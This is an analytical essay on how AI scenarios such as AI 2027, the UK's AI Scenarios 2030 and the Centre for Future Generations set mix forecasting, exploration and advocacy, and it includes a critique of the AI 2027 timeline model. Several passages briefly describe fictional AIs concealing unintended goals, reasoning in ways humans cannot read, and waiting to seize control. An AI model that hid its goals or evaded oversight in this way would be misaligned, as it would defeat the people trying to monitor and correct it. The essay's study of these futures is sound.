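# Exploratory and Advocacy Purposes in Writing AI Scenarios

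## What an AI scenario is for

An AI scenario describes a course of events in the development of artificial intelligence that leads to a possible future. It may or may not include a probability. Government analysts write scenarios to test their plans, and investment researchers use them to look for risks they have overlooked in a portfolio. Forecasters write them to set down what they expect, and policy advocates to show what would follow if a government adopted their policy. One scenario often serves several of these purposes, and its readers then disagree about which one it was written for.

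Scenario writing is much older than modern AI. *The Field of Scenarios* (Goeminne and Mutombo) traces it to the American military of the 1950s, and especially to Herman Kahn's circle at the RAND Corporation. Royal Dutch Shell later brought it into business. Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener used the word "scenario" only for a sequence of developments with its key decisions and turning points. They called a portrait of the world at some later date an "image of the future", and they would not have called a prediction a scenario. Many practitioners have since dropped these restrictions, so readers can now infer very little from the word in a title. *AI Scenarios 2030* (UK Government Office for Science, 2026) defines scenarios as narratives that explore a range of plausible futures, and offers five. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same word for a single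 detailed story about the arrival of superhuman AI, which it presents as a best guess.

### Forecasts, probabilities and dates

A forecast is a claim about what will happen that is definite enough to check afterwards, such as "The most expensive AI training run of 2027 will cost more than $10 billion." A probability is a number from 0 to 100 per cent for how strongly the forecaster expects the claim to come true. A forecaster might give this claim 70 per cent.

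A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome assuming that some event or policy comes first. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise an interview in which Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, gave a roughly 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if the United States and China adopt the slowdown deal that he and his colleagues recommend. He and his co-authors put the chance of that deal, or something like it, at 5 to 20 per cent. Because the 15 per cent figure assumes the deal is adopted, a reader can accept it however likely they think the deal is.

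A best-guess scenario, a single story meant to follow the course its authors think most likely, can be very unlikely as a whole. It combines many claims, and each added detail that could turn out otherwise lowers the probability of the whole story, even if every detail is the most likely option. Eli Lifland, another of the *AI 2027* authors, gave an example in a 2026 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 50). The team had to give its fictional AIs a specific set of goals. It chose the set it found most plausible but, as far as he could remember, gave that set only about a 10 or 20 per cent probability.

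Much of the confusion about AI scenarios comes from mixing up the modal year and the median. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a post from AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario, uses "modal year" for the single year in which a milestone is most likely to arrive and "median" for the date by which there is a 50 per cent chance that it has arrived. Suppose a forecaster gives artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that beats top human experts at practically every cognitive task, a 15 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 14 per cent in 2028, 11 in 2029, 9 in 2030 and 7 in 2031, with the rest spread thinly over later decades. The modal year is 2027, but the median falls in 2031 because the chances add up to only 49 per cent by the end of 2030. The *AI 2027* team was in a similar position when the scenario came out in April 2025. Their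 modal year was 2027, while Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

### Three questions about the future

The most useful classification of scenario types for this report comes from outside AI. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson, Höjer, Dreborg and colleagues, 2006) reorganizes an older division of futures studies into probable, possible and preferable futures around what users need to know. Predictive scenarios are for users who want to know what will happen, explorative scenarios for those who want to know what can happen, and normative scenarios for those who want to know how someone can reach a target set in advance. Each category has two subtypes, which Goeminne and Mutombo describe in detail.

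Predictive scenarios include forecasts and what-if scenarios. Forecasts follow the most likely development and work best over short periods. An estimate of how much electricity American data centres will draw in 2028 is a forecast. What-if scenarios follow from a specified event, as in a pair of estimates with and without a blockade of Taiwan's chip factories. They work like a set of forecasts that diverge at the event, and their writers do not have to consider any of them the most likely.

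Explorative scenarios can be external or strategic. External scenarios cover what the user cannot control. An education ministry might ask how capable and how cheap AI tutors could become by 2035, then look for a school policy that would work in every case. Strategic scenarios include the user's own actions, so the ministry would ask what could happen if it put an AI tutor in every classroom, under both fast and slow progress. Goeminne and Mutombo admit that explorative and what-if scenarios are hard to distinguish. Explorative scenarios usually look further ahead, and their futures differ in basic structure, while what-if futures may differ by a single event.

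Normative scenarios start from a target. A preserving scenario reaches it by adjusting present arrangements, as when a company works out how to halve the energy its models use per query with its current suppliers. A transforming scenario is for cases where present arrangements prevent the target from being met. Writers usually develop one by backcasting, which means describing a future in which the target has been met and then asking what would have to change to get there, often over 25 to 50 years. An example of a transforming scenario would be a plan to hold off superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task) while companies and governments race to build it.

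Börjeson and colleagues did not mean these types to be mutually exclusive, and they note that one study can contain several. Goeminne and Mutombo go further and expect most real scenarios to be hybrids, which could be graded by how predictive, explorative and normative they are. Börjeson and colleagues also count the people a scenario is aimed at among its users, even if they never asked for it. A ministry that commissions a study knows which question it asked, but someone who comes across a viral story about AI has to guess which question the story was meant to answer.

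### Where advocacy fits

Advocacy is writing intended to move readers toward a particular policy or class of policies. The typology sorts scenarios by the question they answer, while advocacy depends on what the writer wants readers to do with the answer. These vary separately, so the division between advocacy and exploration does not match the division between "normative" scenarios and the rest.

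A forecast can be a warning. Someone who believes that the present course ends in disaster, and says so as accurately as possible, makes a prediction and also gives readers a reason to change course. *AI 2027* states that its goal is predictive accuracy and that it is not a recommendation, but it also expresses the hope of starting a conversation about how to steer toward good futures. These aims are consistent, but they leave the forecast with an unstated condition, that nobody heeds it. *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 study that the Club of Rome published from a computer model of world population and resources, shows what can happen when readers miss such a condition. Goeminne and Mutombo say that the model described where the world was heading without profound change. Many readers took it for an unconditional prediction, and when the prediction failed they came to distrust the whole method.

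Exploratory sets can also lean toward a policy. The Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods, describes its five futures as tools rather than predictions, and leaves UK government policy out of all of them so that departments can test any policy. Yet one of its key findings is that AI could cause serious and perhaps existential harm without government intervention. The lean is mild because "government intervention" covers almost anything a state might do. It may also come partly from the design, because every harm in the set occurs without a UK policy response. The set by itself therefore cannot show how much a response would help, and strategic scenarios would be the tool for testing that.

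A normative scenario does not have to advocate anything. A consultant can backcast from a client's target without caring whether the client reaches it. The hopeful ending of *AI 2027* is a less clear-cut example. For that ending, *AI 2027* looks for the likeliest way for humans to stay in control, which is a question about how to reach a target, but it says that it does not recommend the route it found.

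AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), is normative and openly advocates a plan, but much of it is predictive. *AI 2040* recommends that governments adopt the plan, though the group does not expect them to, and presents what happens after adoption as a prediction. In the terms above, it is a recommendation scenario that contains a conditional forecast of what would happen if the plan were adopted.

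### Intention, form and effect

People who dispute whether a scenario is "really" advocacy are often talking about different things. One critic means that it was written to change policy, another that it reads like a campaign document, and a third that politicians acted on it. These claims are about intention, form and effect, so each needs different evidence.

Intention is what the authors wanted the text to do. They may well have had more than one, and outsiders know their intentions mainly from what they say and how they behave afterwards. Lifland told AXRP that the team wanted a realistic scenario because it had found none that followed events through to the end. He added that a story reaches a wide audience and feels more pressing than an abstract argument. Wanting many readers is not in itself advocacy, but it gives a writer a reason to choose the more gripping version of a scene, regardless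 of which is more accurate.

Anyone can check a scenario's form on the page by seeing how many futures it describes, whether they carry probabilities, and whether a favoured policy appears in them. Form is the easiest of the three to establish, but a poor guide to the other two. *AI 2027* and *Plan A* share four authors and tell much the same kind of story, with dated events and technical supplements. A reader who opened either one in the middle would have trouble telling whether it was a best guess or a recommendation. The front matter makes this clear, and AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* launch post repeats that the story is what its authors think should happen, not what they think will. Axios' *First look* (2026) picked up the distinction, calling the new work a prescription and the earlier one a report predicting dire outcomes.

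Authors have much less control over a scenario's effect, meaning what readers come to believe and do. According to the AI Futures Project, several newspapers implied that its authors had been confident of a 2027 arrival. Some then compared the old modal year with a newer median, which made the authors' change of mind look larger than it was. The group calls this an error but takes some of the blame, because it had not displayed its old medians prominently. Lifland thinks the title contributed, which seems right, because a year in a title looks like a forecast however many caveats follow it.

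Readers can also find recommendations where none were declared. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, an earlier set of British government scenarios, was meant to help policymakers explore what different AI futures might imply. Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, logged it as advice on dedicated governance structures in *Government Office for Science published AI 2030 Scenarios report including recommendations*. A separate entry on unilateral conduct filed it under the regulation of dominant firms. This may be partly because the database has to assign every document to a policy instrument, but an official who searched it would think that the government's scientists had recommended both measures.

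The widest gap between a scenario's stated intention and its effect came in February 2026 with CitriniResearch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an essay written as a market memo from June 2028. It opens by calling itself a scenario, not a prediction, and says its only aim is to model a neglected possibility. Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026) reported that the post launching the essay drew 19 million views in a day. Two days after the essay was published, Bloomberg Law's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026) reported that it had fuelled a selloff and that Alap Shah, a co-author, was now calling for a tax on AI gains.

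Readers can't infer the authors' intention directly from these events. The authors could have described a falling market without wanting one, and Shah may have come to favour the tax by thinking the scenario through. But someone who wanted the tax from the start could have written the same preface, so readers couldn't tell from the preface alone which was the case.

### The main cases

The table goes by what the authors themselves declared, and adds a qualification where their other statements complicate the answer.

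| Case | Declared purpose | Futures | Probability given? | Policy recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Scenarios 2030* | Explore uncertainty and stress-test policy | Five | No | No, though one finding warns of harm without government intervention |
| *AI 2027* | Predict accurately | One story with two endings | For dates and some other parts | No, though the authors prefer slowing down to racing |
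| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Recommend a policy and stress-test it | One, set against four alternative plans | 5–20% that something like it happens | Yes, an international deal to slow AI development |
| Citrini scenario | Model a neglected possibility | One | None in the preface | None in the preface; a co-author soon called for an AI tax |

Only *Plan A* has a plain "yes" in the last column, but the authors in all the other rows have also said something, in the text or soon after it, that favours one kind of response over another. This raises the questions of whether the wish to persuade makes a scenario less accurate, and what authors should disclose so that readers can judge the story without guessing at their motives.

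## Building a set of scenarios to map the range of futures

People who want to test a plan, rather than predict what will happen, usually write several exploratory scenarios at once. The first futures that come to mind may all be versions of the same worry, so writers normally start from what they don't know.

### From unknowns to stories

Building a set of scenarios starts with a list of critical uncertainties, which are factors that strongly shape the future and whose outcome nobody knows. The list leaves out important developments that everyone expects, because every scenario will include them. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), the predecessor of the 2026 British set, gives the fullest account of the steps. In 2023, the Office listed 27 smaller unknowns and grouped them into five critical uncertainties: capability, ownership and access, safety, level of use,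 and geopolitics. It assumed that the most advanced models would improve at least somewhat.

Each uncertainty then needs a range, which the Office set by writing two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. On access, for example, a few big companies control the best models at one extreme, and start-ups and open-source developers run their own at the other. The Office admitted that allowing only two outcomes per uncertainty was unrealistic, but this kept the number of possible combinations across the five uncertainties down to 32.

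Many of the 32 combinations make little sense. To find them, the Office used morphological analysis, which means systematically combining the possible values of each factor and checking which ones fit together. Analysts compare outcomes two at a time rather than imagining 32 whole worlds, and they strike out every combination containing a pair that can't occur together. With two outcomes per factor, each rejected pair rules out a quarter of the grid, here eight combinations. This makes the method quick, but one doubtful rejection can wrongly remove several plausible scenarios.

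The checks left 13 combinations. Experts then voted for the five that seemed most diverse and interesting, rather than the five most likely. Finally, the Office wrote the narratives, adding back the detail that the two-way choices had removed and describing how each world could come about by 2030.

Once the scenarios are written, policy teams test a proposed policy against each one, asking whether it still works, who gains or loses, and what they would have to change. They can call the policy robust if it works in every scenario. If it fails in one, they know which future needs a fallback.

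### The 2026 British set

For *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, the Government Office for Science kept this method and most of the framework. Reviewers had pointed out that how widely people use AI is a separate matter from what happens to their jobs, so the Office split labour displacement from adoption and now has six critical uncertainties. It also moved constraints such as computing shortages under capability, and renamed safety "security". It scores every scenario from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty.

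| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score can indicate a bad outcome. For example, a 5 on labour displacement means that AI replaces large numbers of workers. A score of 1 does not mean zero, since even the lowest capability score means systems substantially better than those of 2026.

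In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 and AI adds little to growth. Open Frontier has the same capability score as Slow Burn, but open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have nearly caught up with closed ones. AI is cheap and cyberattacks are frequent. In Take-Off, the leading systems outperform experts at almost all cognitive tasks from 2029 and conceal goals that nobody meant to give them.

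The most useful part of the design is the middle pair of scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, which have the same capability score but different outcomes. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks and unemployment is stable. In Transformation Economy, firms automate whole roles, only half of the displaced workers find new jobs, and much of the profit goes abroad. A department that compares the two can see which of its problems come from the technology and which come from how firms and markets use it.

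The Office expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios, or to start in one and move into another. Slow Burn, for example, ends with a warning that a late breakthrough could catch institutions off guard.

Four of the five have a counterpart in the earlier set. Some changes fixed inconsistencies. For example, the Government Office for Science raised adoption in Transformation Economy from 3 to 5, because jobs can't disappear on that scale unless a great many firms use AI. It also merged two overlapping stories about dangerous advanced AI into Take-Off. Augmented Growth is new. In 2024 the Office deliberately excluded any largely benign future, because most of its experts thought a good outcome would need policy intervention and the scenarios contained none. Readers therefore couldn't use the old set to explore what would happen if a good outcome needed no intervention.

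### Why the British government is missing from its own scenarios

Suppose that every scenario included a British licensing law for advanced AI. A department that wanted to compare licensing with stricter liability rules would first have to work out what licensing had achieved in each scenario and remove those effects. Because the five scenarios include no British policy, the department can test both proposals against them directly. The rule also stops the writers from using a policy they like to improve a scenario's outcome.

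The rule that the British government does nothing until 2030 makes the scenarios less realistic, and the Office conceded in 2024 that nobody could plausibly imagine such inaction. The rule covers only Britain. In Take-Off, for example, the United States merges its leading AI companies into a public-private partnership and China nationalises its AI sector.

The rule is hardest to apply in Augmented Growth, where allies including the EU and the Five Eyes agree on shared safety standards. The United Kingdom belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance, so its government has presumably agreed to the standards. A department that wants to know whether Britain should join such an agreement therefore can't treat this scenario as one that leaves out British policy.

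Users can also narrow the set. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted it, officials assumed AI would be highly capable and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. They thought the main question for health care was how to deploy and govern advanced AI, not whether it would exist. That may be right, but they can't use their version to test how a hospital plan that depends on very capable AI would fare if AI turned out to be less capable.

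### A larger grid in Brussels

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, applied a similar procedure. It started with 25 factors that could change a major policy or investment decision, and kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible. Each became a yes-or-no question with a definition. For example, the answer on international agreement is "yes" only if at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, adopt a binding framework that restricts the development of the most powerful models. The nine questions give 512 combinations of answers.

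The team then rejected pairs and triplets of answers that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. Some of these choices are debatable. For example, the team rejected as unrealistic an arms race between the US and China without automated AI research, reasoning that governments would not make AI a top security priority without the rapid gains that automation brings. Yet Open Frontier, one of the five British scenarios, comes close to that world, with weaker AI, rival American and Chinese spheres, export controls and conflict in East Asia.

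The Centre grouped what was left into ten storylines and showed drafts to 20 experts from universities, civil society and government, excluding people with direct industry ties. The experts' comments changed the stories. The draft arms race story ended in acute conflict, but some experts pointed to a long standoff between several powers, so the Centre decided to include both versions.

The published set has five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Arms Race, Diplomacy and Take-off) with two endings each. In one ending of Take-off, AI systems run a prosperous world mostly for human benefit, and in the other they have only been waiting to seize control. Including both endings separates high capability from harm. The British Take-Off, by contrast, has the highest capability score and the lowest scores for security and cooperation, so a reader can't tell how much of the harm comes from capability and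 how much from the race.

Agreement between the two sets is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Centre took the British work as support for its own choice of method, and at least two people, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hamish Hobbs, contributed to both projects.

### Did the recommendations come from the scenarios?

The Centre for Future Generations published policy advice with its set of scenarios. *The closing window for AI governance* says that governments need more technical expertise, faster policymaking and better foresight. These measures would be sensible in almost any future, but the Centre did not work through how they would apply in each scenario.

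The case for urgency rests on the claim that non-disruptive futures are unlikely. The Centre supports this claim with current events such as strikes in Hollywood, AI systems that outperform doctors at diagnosis, and export controls on chips. These may be good evidence, but they don't come from the scenarios, which could not have established the claim. The Centre assigned the scenarios no likelihoods and picked them partly because they were thought-provoking, which leaves few dull futures in the set, however likely those futures are.

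The set even includes a fairly calm scenario. In "A bright winter", one of the Plateau endings in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, slower progress gives most people time to adapt, and by 2029 they increasingly see AI as just another tool. The headline of the Centre's press release, *‘Business-as-usual’ AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis*, nevertheless changed "unlikely" to "impossible". The 2025 recommendations were added to the set, and the strongest claim behind them goes beyond anything in the scenarios.

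The Centre for Future Generations' April 2026 follow-up, *AI Preparedness*, does this much better. Seven staff members rated more than forty policy options, partly on how each would perform in all five scenarios, and kept twenty. They also explained where each option matters most. A unified European capital market, for instance, is critical in Big AI and Arms Race but less urgent in Plateau. They flagged an option as controversial if three or more raters saw serious downsides in particular futures.

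Here the scenarios helped filter the policy options, but they were not the only influence on the selection. Many of the candidates came from an earlier paper on Europe and artificial general intelligence, and the raters also named their ten favourites, which counted in the final selection. Requiring options to be useful across several futures also favours some kinds of policy over others. A halt to large training runs might be vital in Take-off and pointless in Plateau, so it would probably drop out, while hiring experts and building data centres would stay in.

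The Centre for Future Generations has been open about wanting to influence European officials. Its grant application for further work, *AI scenarios for EU policymakers*, promises to "build awareness and urgency" among them. The Centre wrote the application after publishing the scenarios, so it is better evidence of how the Centre meant to use them than of why it built them. Still, it gives readers a reason to check which calm futures are missing.

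### Where preferences get in

The first choice is which uncertainties to include, and it is probably the hardest to notice. The Centre for Future Generations dropped job losses from its core list because it saw them as largely a consequence of how autonomous AI becomes, while the British Office gave them their own axis. Both decisions are defensible, but the British set would be far more useful to a trade union. The Office also acknowledges its "techno-political" framing and suggests that policymakers add topics it underplays, such as loneliness, education and the quality of jobs.

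A scenario's name shapes readers' expectations before they reach the first event. It is hard to read one called "Decentralised mayhem" or "Silicon blackmail" with an open mind. When the British Office renamed its "AI Wild West" scenario "Open Frontier", it also gave more space to the opportunities that open models would bring.

The Centre for Future Generations left out worlds where anyone can download a very powerful model and nobody does great harm with it. It did so because it thought stories about misuse would be more useful to policymakers and it wanted to limit the number of scenarios, not because it considered such worlds improbable. By the arithmetic above, excluding this one pair of answers removes 128 of the 512 combinations. The Centre deserves credit for explaining the exclusion on its methodology page. But someone who reads only the stories will see serious misuse wherever there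 are powerful open models, and may mistake a decision about scope for a finding. The closest scenario to the excluded worlds is "A bright winter", where open models do little harm but AI progress has stalled.

Readers also tend to take the middle scenario as the most likely. The British set encourages this by sorting its scenarios into futures where progress has slowed, continued or taken off, since "continued" sounds like the default. The Government Office for Science reports that by February 2026 AI could complete software tasks that take people 12 hours, with about a 50 per cent success rate, and that the length of such tasks doubles roughly every seven months. At that pace, AI would reach month-long tasks in the spring of 2028, whereas the "continued" scenario describes that level for 2030. The Office reasonably warns that these are tidy, checkable tasks and says that it did not simply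 extrapolate the trend. "Continued" is therefore a judgement, and arguably a cautious one.

A middle scenario is not always midway between the best and worst cases. In the new climate scenarios described in Manila Bulletin's *The worst climate future is less likely* (2026), warming by the end of the century reaches about 3.5°C in the worst case and 3°C in the "middle" one, which is much closer to the worst case than to the best.

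### A survey with three boxes

A dispute over an expert survey shows how much the most extreme scenarios in a set matter. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published results from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In one question, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked which scenario would best match reality, without offering "none of these" as an option.

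A critic objected that even the "slow" scenario was very ambitious. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, write literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student, and control household robots that unload a dishwasher. Anyone who expected less still had to choose "slow", and the label suggested that this much progress was the least one could reasonably expect.

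One of the survey's authors replied that "best matching" covers anything slower than the slow scenario or faster than the rapid one, and that the question was not meant to measure the extremes. More scenarios would also have tired respondents and lowered the quality of their answers, and other questions in the survey covered a wider range. Some people had made the opposite complaint, that the slow scenario had already arrived.

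AI has progressed faster at software than the critic expected. The 12-hour figure from February 2026 is close to the slow scenario's standard, almost five years early, although test tasks are not freelance jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that specialists and highly accurate forecasters had also underestimated progress on three well-known AI tests. The critic had a better case on household robots, which the forecasting site Metaculus did not expect until 2032.

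The complaint about the format still holds. A "best match" answer groups someone who expects slightly less progress than the slow scenario describes with someone who expects none at all, and nobody can separate them afterwards. Two more answer options, "slower than all of these" and "faster than all of these", would easily have solved the problem.

The critic also found a plainer mistake in the Institute's report of a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. The question had asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030, which is different from the probability of rapid progress. Someone who is certain that 30 per cent of the panel will choose a scenario and someone who thinks this only slightly more likely than not would both answer "30". The Institute accepted the point and corrected the wording. A comment on *Introducing LEAP* quotes the new version, which says that the average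 expert expects 23 per cent of panellists to say that the state of AI is closest to the rapid scenario.

### Should a set come with probabilities?

The British Office put likelihoods outside the scope of its report, arguing that under deep uncertainty even the range of possibilities is unknown, so more data and calculation won't settle the matter. The Centre for Future Generations considered including likelihoods but decided against it. It wanted readers to think about each future and the decisions that lead to it, and if the futures were ranked, readers would be tempted to prepare only for the most likely one. The British scenarios also overlap, which makes likelihoods hard to assign. If 2030 has both the cheap Chinese models of Open Frontier and the unemployment of Transformation Economy, it is unclear which scenario came true.

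However, a finance ministry deciding how much to spend on protection against the Take-Off scenario needs to know whether its probability is nearer 2 or 30 per cent. If the scenarios come without probabilities, officials will supply their own, perhaps by treating all five as equally likely or by settling on the middle one.

Authors also tend to reveal their views on likelihood inadvertently. The Centre did so with the word "unlikely". The British Office expects the market for the most advanced AI to stay highly concentrated until 2030, yet in its Open Frontier scenario many companies and countries compete at the frontier. This implies that Open Frontier is less likely than the other four scenarios, but the Office doesn't say by how much.

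*Extreme climate scenario fades, but warming continues* (Brändlin, 2026) describes a worst-case climate scenario that served for years as a stark warning. The rapid spread of renewable energy has since helped shift the trend in emissions, and the worst case in the new set of scenarios is a full degree cooler. When scientists replace a scenario because the world has moved away from it, they are judging its likelihood, even if they never assigned it a probability.

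The best compromise is probably to assign probabilities to the factors but not to the stories. The Centre's nine yes-or-no questions are precise enough for forecasters to answer. The three British capability trajectories would also work if someone drew clear boundaries between them and added the two missing categories at the ends of the range. A department could then judge how seriously to take rapid progress without anyone having to claim to know the odds of a whole story.

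### A test for balance

Every set of scenarios involves choices like these. No single choice makes a set propaganda, but together they can if they all favor the same side. One quick check is to take two opposed policies and see whether each fails in at least one scenario.

The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios show how both the free release of powerful open-weight models and a ban on it could fail, even though the Centre left out the best case for openness. In "Decentralised mayhem", a research collective breaks a model's safeguards, and uncensored copies set off a wave of automated hacking. In "Big AI", the United States moves against open models after a series of deepfake crises, and a few firms end up with so much power that, in one ending, even governments can't challenge them.

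This suggests that the test also needs to check whether each side can find a future in which its policy succeeds. For supporters of open release, the only such future is "A bright winter", where the models never become very powerful.

In the British set, too, fast adoption of AI and strict limits on it each fail in at least one scenario. Fast adoption fails badly in Take-Off, where untrustworthy systems gain control of critical infrastructure. Strict limits fail in Slow Burn, where harms are already mostly under control and further limits would hold back an economy that gains little from AI. But someone who wants the government to leave AI alone can point to a tolerable outcome only in Slow Burn. The scenarios with more capable AI are Take-Off, Transformation Economy, where unemployment is at recession levels, and Augmented Growth, which relies on international standards.

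In both sets, the lighter-touch position leads to a good outcome only if AI stops improving quickly. The teams may believe this, and they may be right. But it is a prediction about what happens when AI is powerful and rules are weak, and neither team has put a probability on it.

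## Writing one best-guess story and scoring it

The British and Brussels teams assigned no probabilities to their scenarios, so very little that happens by 2030 could prove either team wrong. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is easier to check because it tells a single story with dates. It gave its goal as "predictive accuracy" and argued that concrete predictions would let people judge years later who had been right. As of December 2026, enough of those dates have passed to begin scoring the story.

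### How the team wrote it

The team wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until it reached an ending. It then scrapped the draft and started over. The authors say they weren't trying to reach any particular ending. Working forwards makes a story harder to steer, because each event has to follow from the last. But by the second pass they knew where the first had led, and readers have only the finished text from which to judge whether they steered the story. The hopeful ending is an exception, which the authors say they deliberately added as a second branch.

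The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, role-playing games in which people act out a crisis as the governments and companies involved. More than 100 people gave feedback, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and dozens in technical work. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The team also published five research supplements on questions such as when AI would automate coding, how fast progress would be after that, and what goals the AIs would have.

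The authors trusted their account of 2025 and 2026 more than their account of 2027. For the first two years they relied heavily on extending existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. In 2027 AI speeds up AI research so much that progress outpaces those trends, and the authors thought that year's progress could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than they described. So far, readers can check only the part of the story that relied heavily on extending trends.

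### What one story offers, and what it costs

A dated chain of events lets readers find the exact step they reject. In AI 2027, for example, the fictional company OpenBrain has its AIs reason in long strings of numbers instead of English in March 2027, so humans can no longer read their reasoning. AI 2027 adds that if the first AIs to automate AI research still reason in mostly honest English, people will notice misaligned goals much more easily, and the story should be more optimistic. A reader who accepts everything up to February 2027 but rejects this step knows where they disagree and can look for evidence on that point. Readers of an exploratory set have no such claim to reject, because nobody claims that any step is likely.

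The authors also found that writing out the whole course of events made them notice questions and connections they had missed. Someone making a general argument that AI "might escape control" doesn't have to say how.

A single best-guess story covers only a narrow range of futures. A ministry that tests its plan against *AI 2027* learns whether the plan works in one future with two endings. The authors explored many other branches while writing, but readers can't use them. To make up for this, the authors offered prizes for rival scenarios and invited critics to branch off wherever they thought the story first went wrong.

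### An attack on the timeline models

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a computational physicist writing as titotal, examines the roughly 300 lines of code behind the timelines supplement. The code estimates when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply.

One of its two methods starts from the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR. An 80 per cent time horizon of one hour means an AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take a skilled human an hour. The code set the early-2025 horizon at 15 minutes, and the forecasters chose the horizon they thought a superhuman coder would need. They gave a probability of about 40 to 45 per cent to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10 per cent less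 time than the one before.

The trouble with this curve is that the horizon becomes infinite in a finite time. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. Neither the starting horizon nor the target appears in that sum, so they make little difference to the result. A Reddit user showed this by cutting the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, and the median was 2035.

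The alternative "exponential" curve also bent upwards, because the code added a boost from AI-assisted research to every option. When titotal projected that boost back in time, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66 per cent faster than in 2022. Nikola Jurkovic, one of the model's two main forecasters, had estimated the gain from AI assistance at 3 to 30 per cent.

The team preferred its other method, "benchmarks and gaps". The write-up described fitting a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research skills, to estimate when AI would match the best humans on it. But the code didn't use the fit, and the forecasters entered their own date ranges instead. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031, while the fitted curve gave early 2026 to early 2027. A graph in the scenario, which the authors had shared as a way to check whether real progress was keeping pace,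 didn't come from the model either. Lifland said the graph was only meant to give a rough sense of the model.

The broadest objection is that the data do little to narrow the forecast. METR had 11 data points at the time, and titotal drew six curves that arguably fit them. The superhuman coder arrives within about a year on some curves, in the 2030s on others, and never on one.

### What the authors conceded

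Lifland replied the same day. He conceded several mistakes, including the graph, and paid titotal a $500 bounty. He defended using personal judgement where no data existed, and called the model the least bad one available.

*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, a fuller answer published in December 2025, gives the combined effect of all the corrections, including those from a second critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the team's own. With Lifland's settings, the time-horizon method's median for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to 30 per cent. Fixing only the bug that titotal had directly identified, which was in the research boost, moved the median by nine months. That bug also explained most of the mismatch with 2022. The team admitted that they hadn't run the model backwards before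 publishing it.

They said, however, that they should have given the steep curve more weight. Their main argument is that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon by definition, and a horizon can reach infinity in a finite time only if it grows faster than exponentially. This is a decent reason to expect the curve to bend at some point, but it doesn't establish when, or why each doubling should take 10 per cent less time rather than 2 or 20.

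A correction of more than two years is very large for a model that accompanied a story about 2027. The authors call such revisions normal in a young field, which may be true, but then readers should not have put much trust in the published curves. The critique damaged the model far more than it damaged the claim that 2027 was plausible, because a 30 per cent chance by the end of that year still makes the scenario worth taking seriously.

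Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the 80 per cent horizon reached three hours in April 2026. Starting from 15 minutes in early 2025, METR's long-run trend of doubling every seven months would have reached only about one hour by then. A steady doubling every 4.5 months gives a little over two hours, and the authors' steep curve gives nearly three. The comparison is rough because METR revised its set of tasks in the meantime. It counts against the seven-month trend, but the two faster curves are still too close together to tell apart.

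### Did the models produce the story's dates?

The order of events suggests that the story wasn't based on the timelines model. The AI Futures Project dates the first draft of the story to January 2024, when Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027, as it had been since December 2022. Lifland first mentions early versions of the model in December 2024.

In February 2025 Kokotajlo, the lead author, moved his median to 2028 because of the argument behind the benchmarks-and-gaps method. The story kept its superhuman coder in March 2027, so the modelling had moved him away from the date in his own scenario. Lifland also treated the models as only one input. The models' two versions had medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, while his own was 2030, partly because he allowed for errors in the models.

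The models therefore accompanied the dates and helped the authors check whether 2027 was reasonable, but the presentation made this unclear. A box in the scenario headed "Why we forecast a superhuman coder in early 2027" goes from METR's trend to the date, and most readers would assume that the trend had produced the date. In their December reply, however, the authors say they wanted to give readers some sense of why they thought 2027 was plausible.

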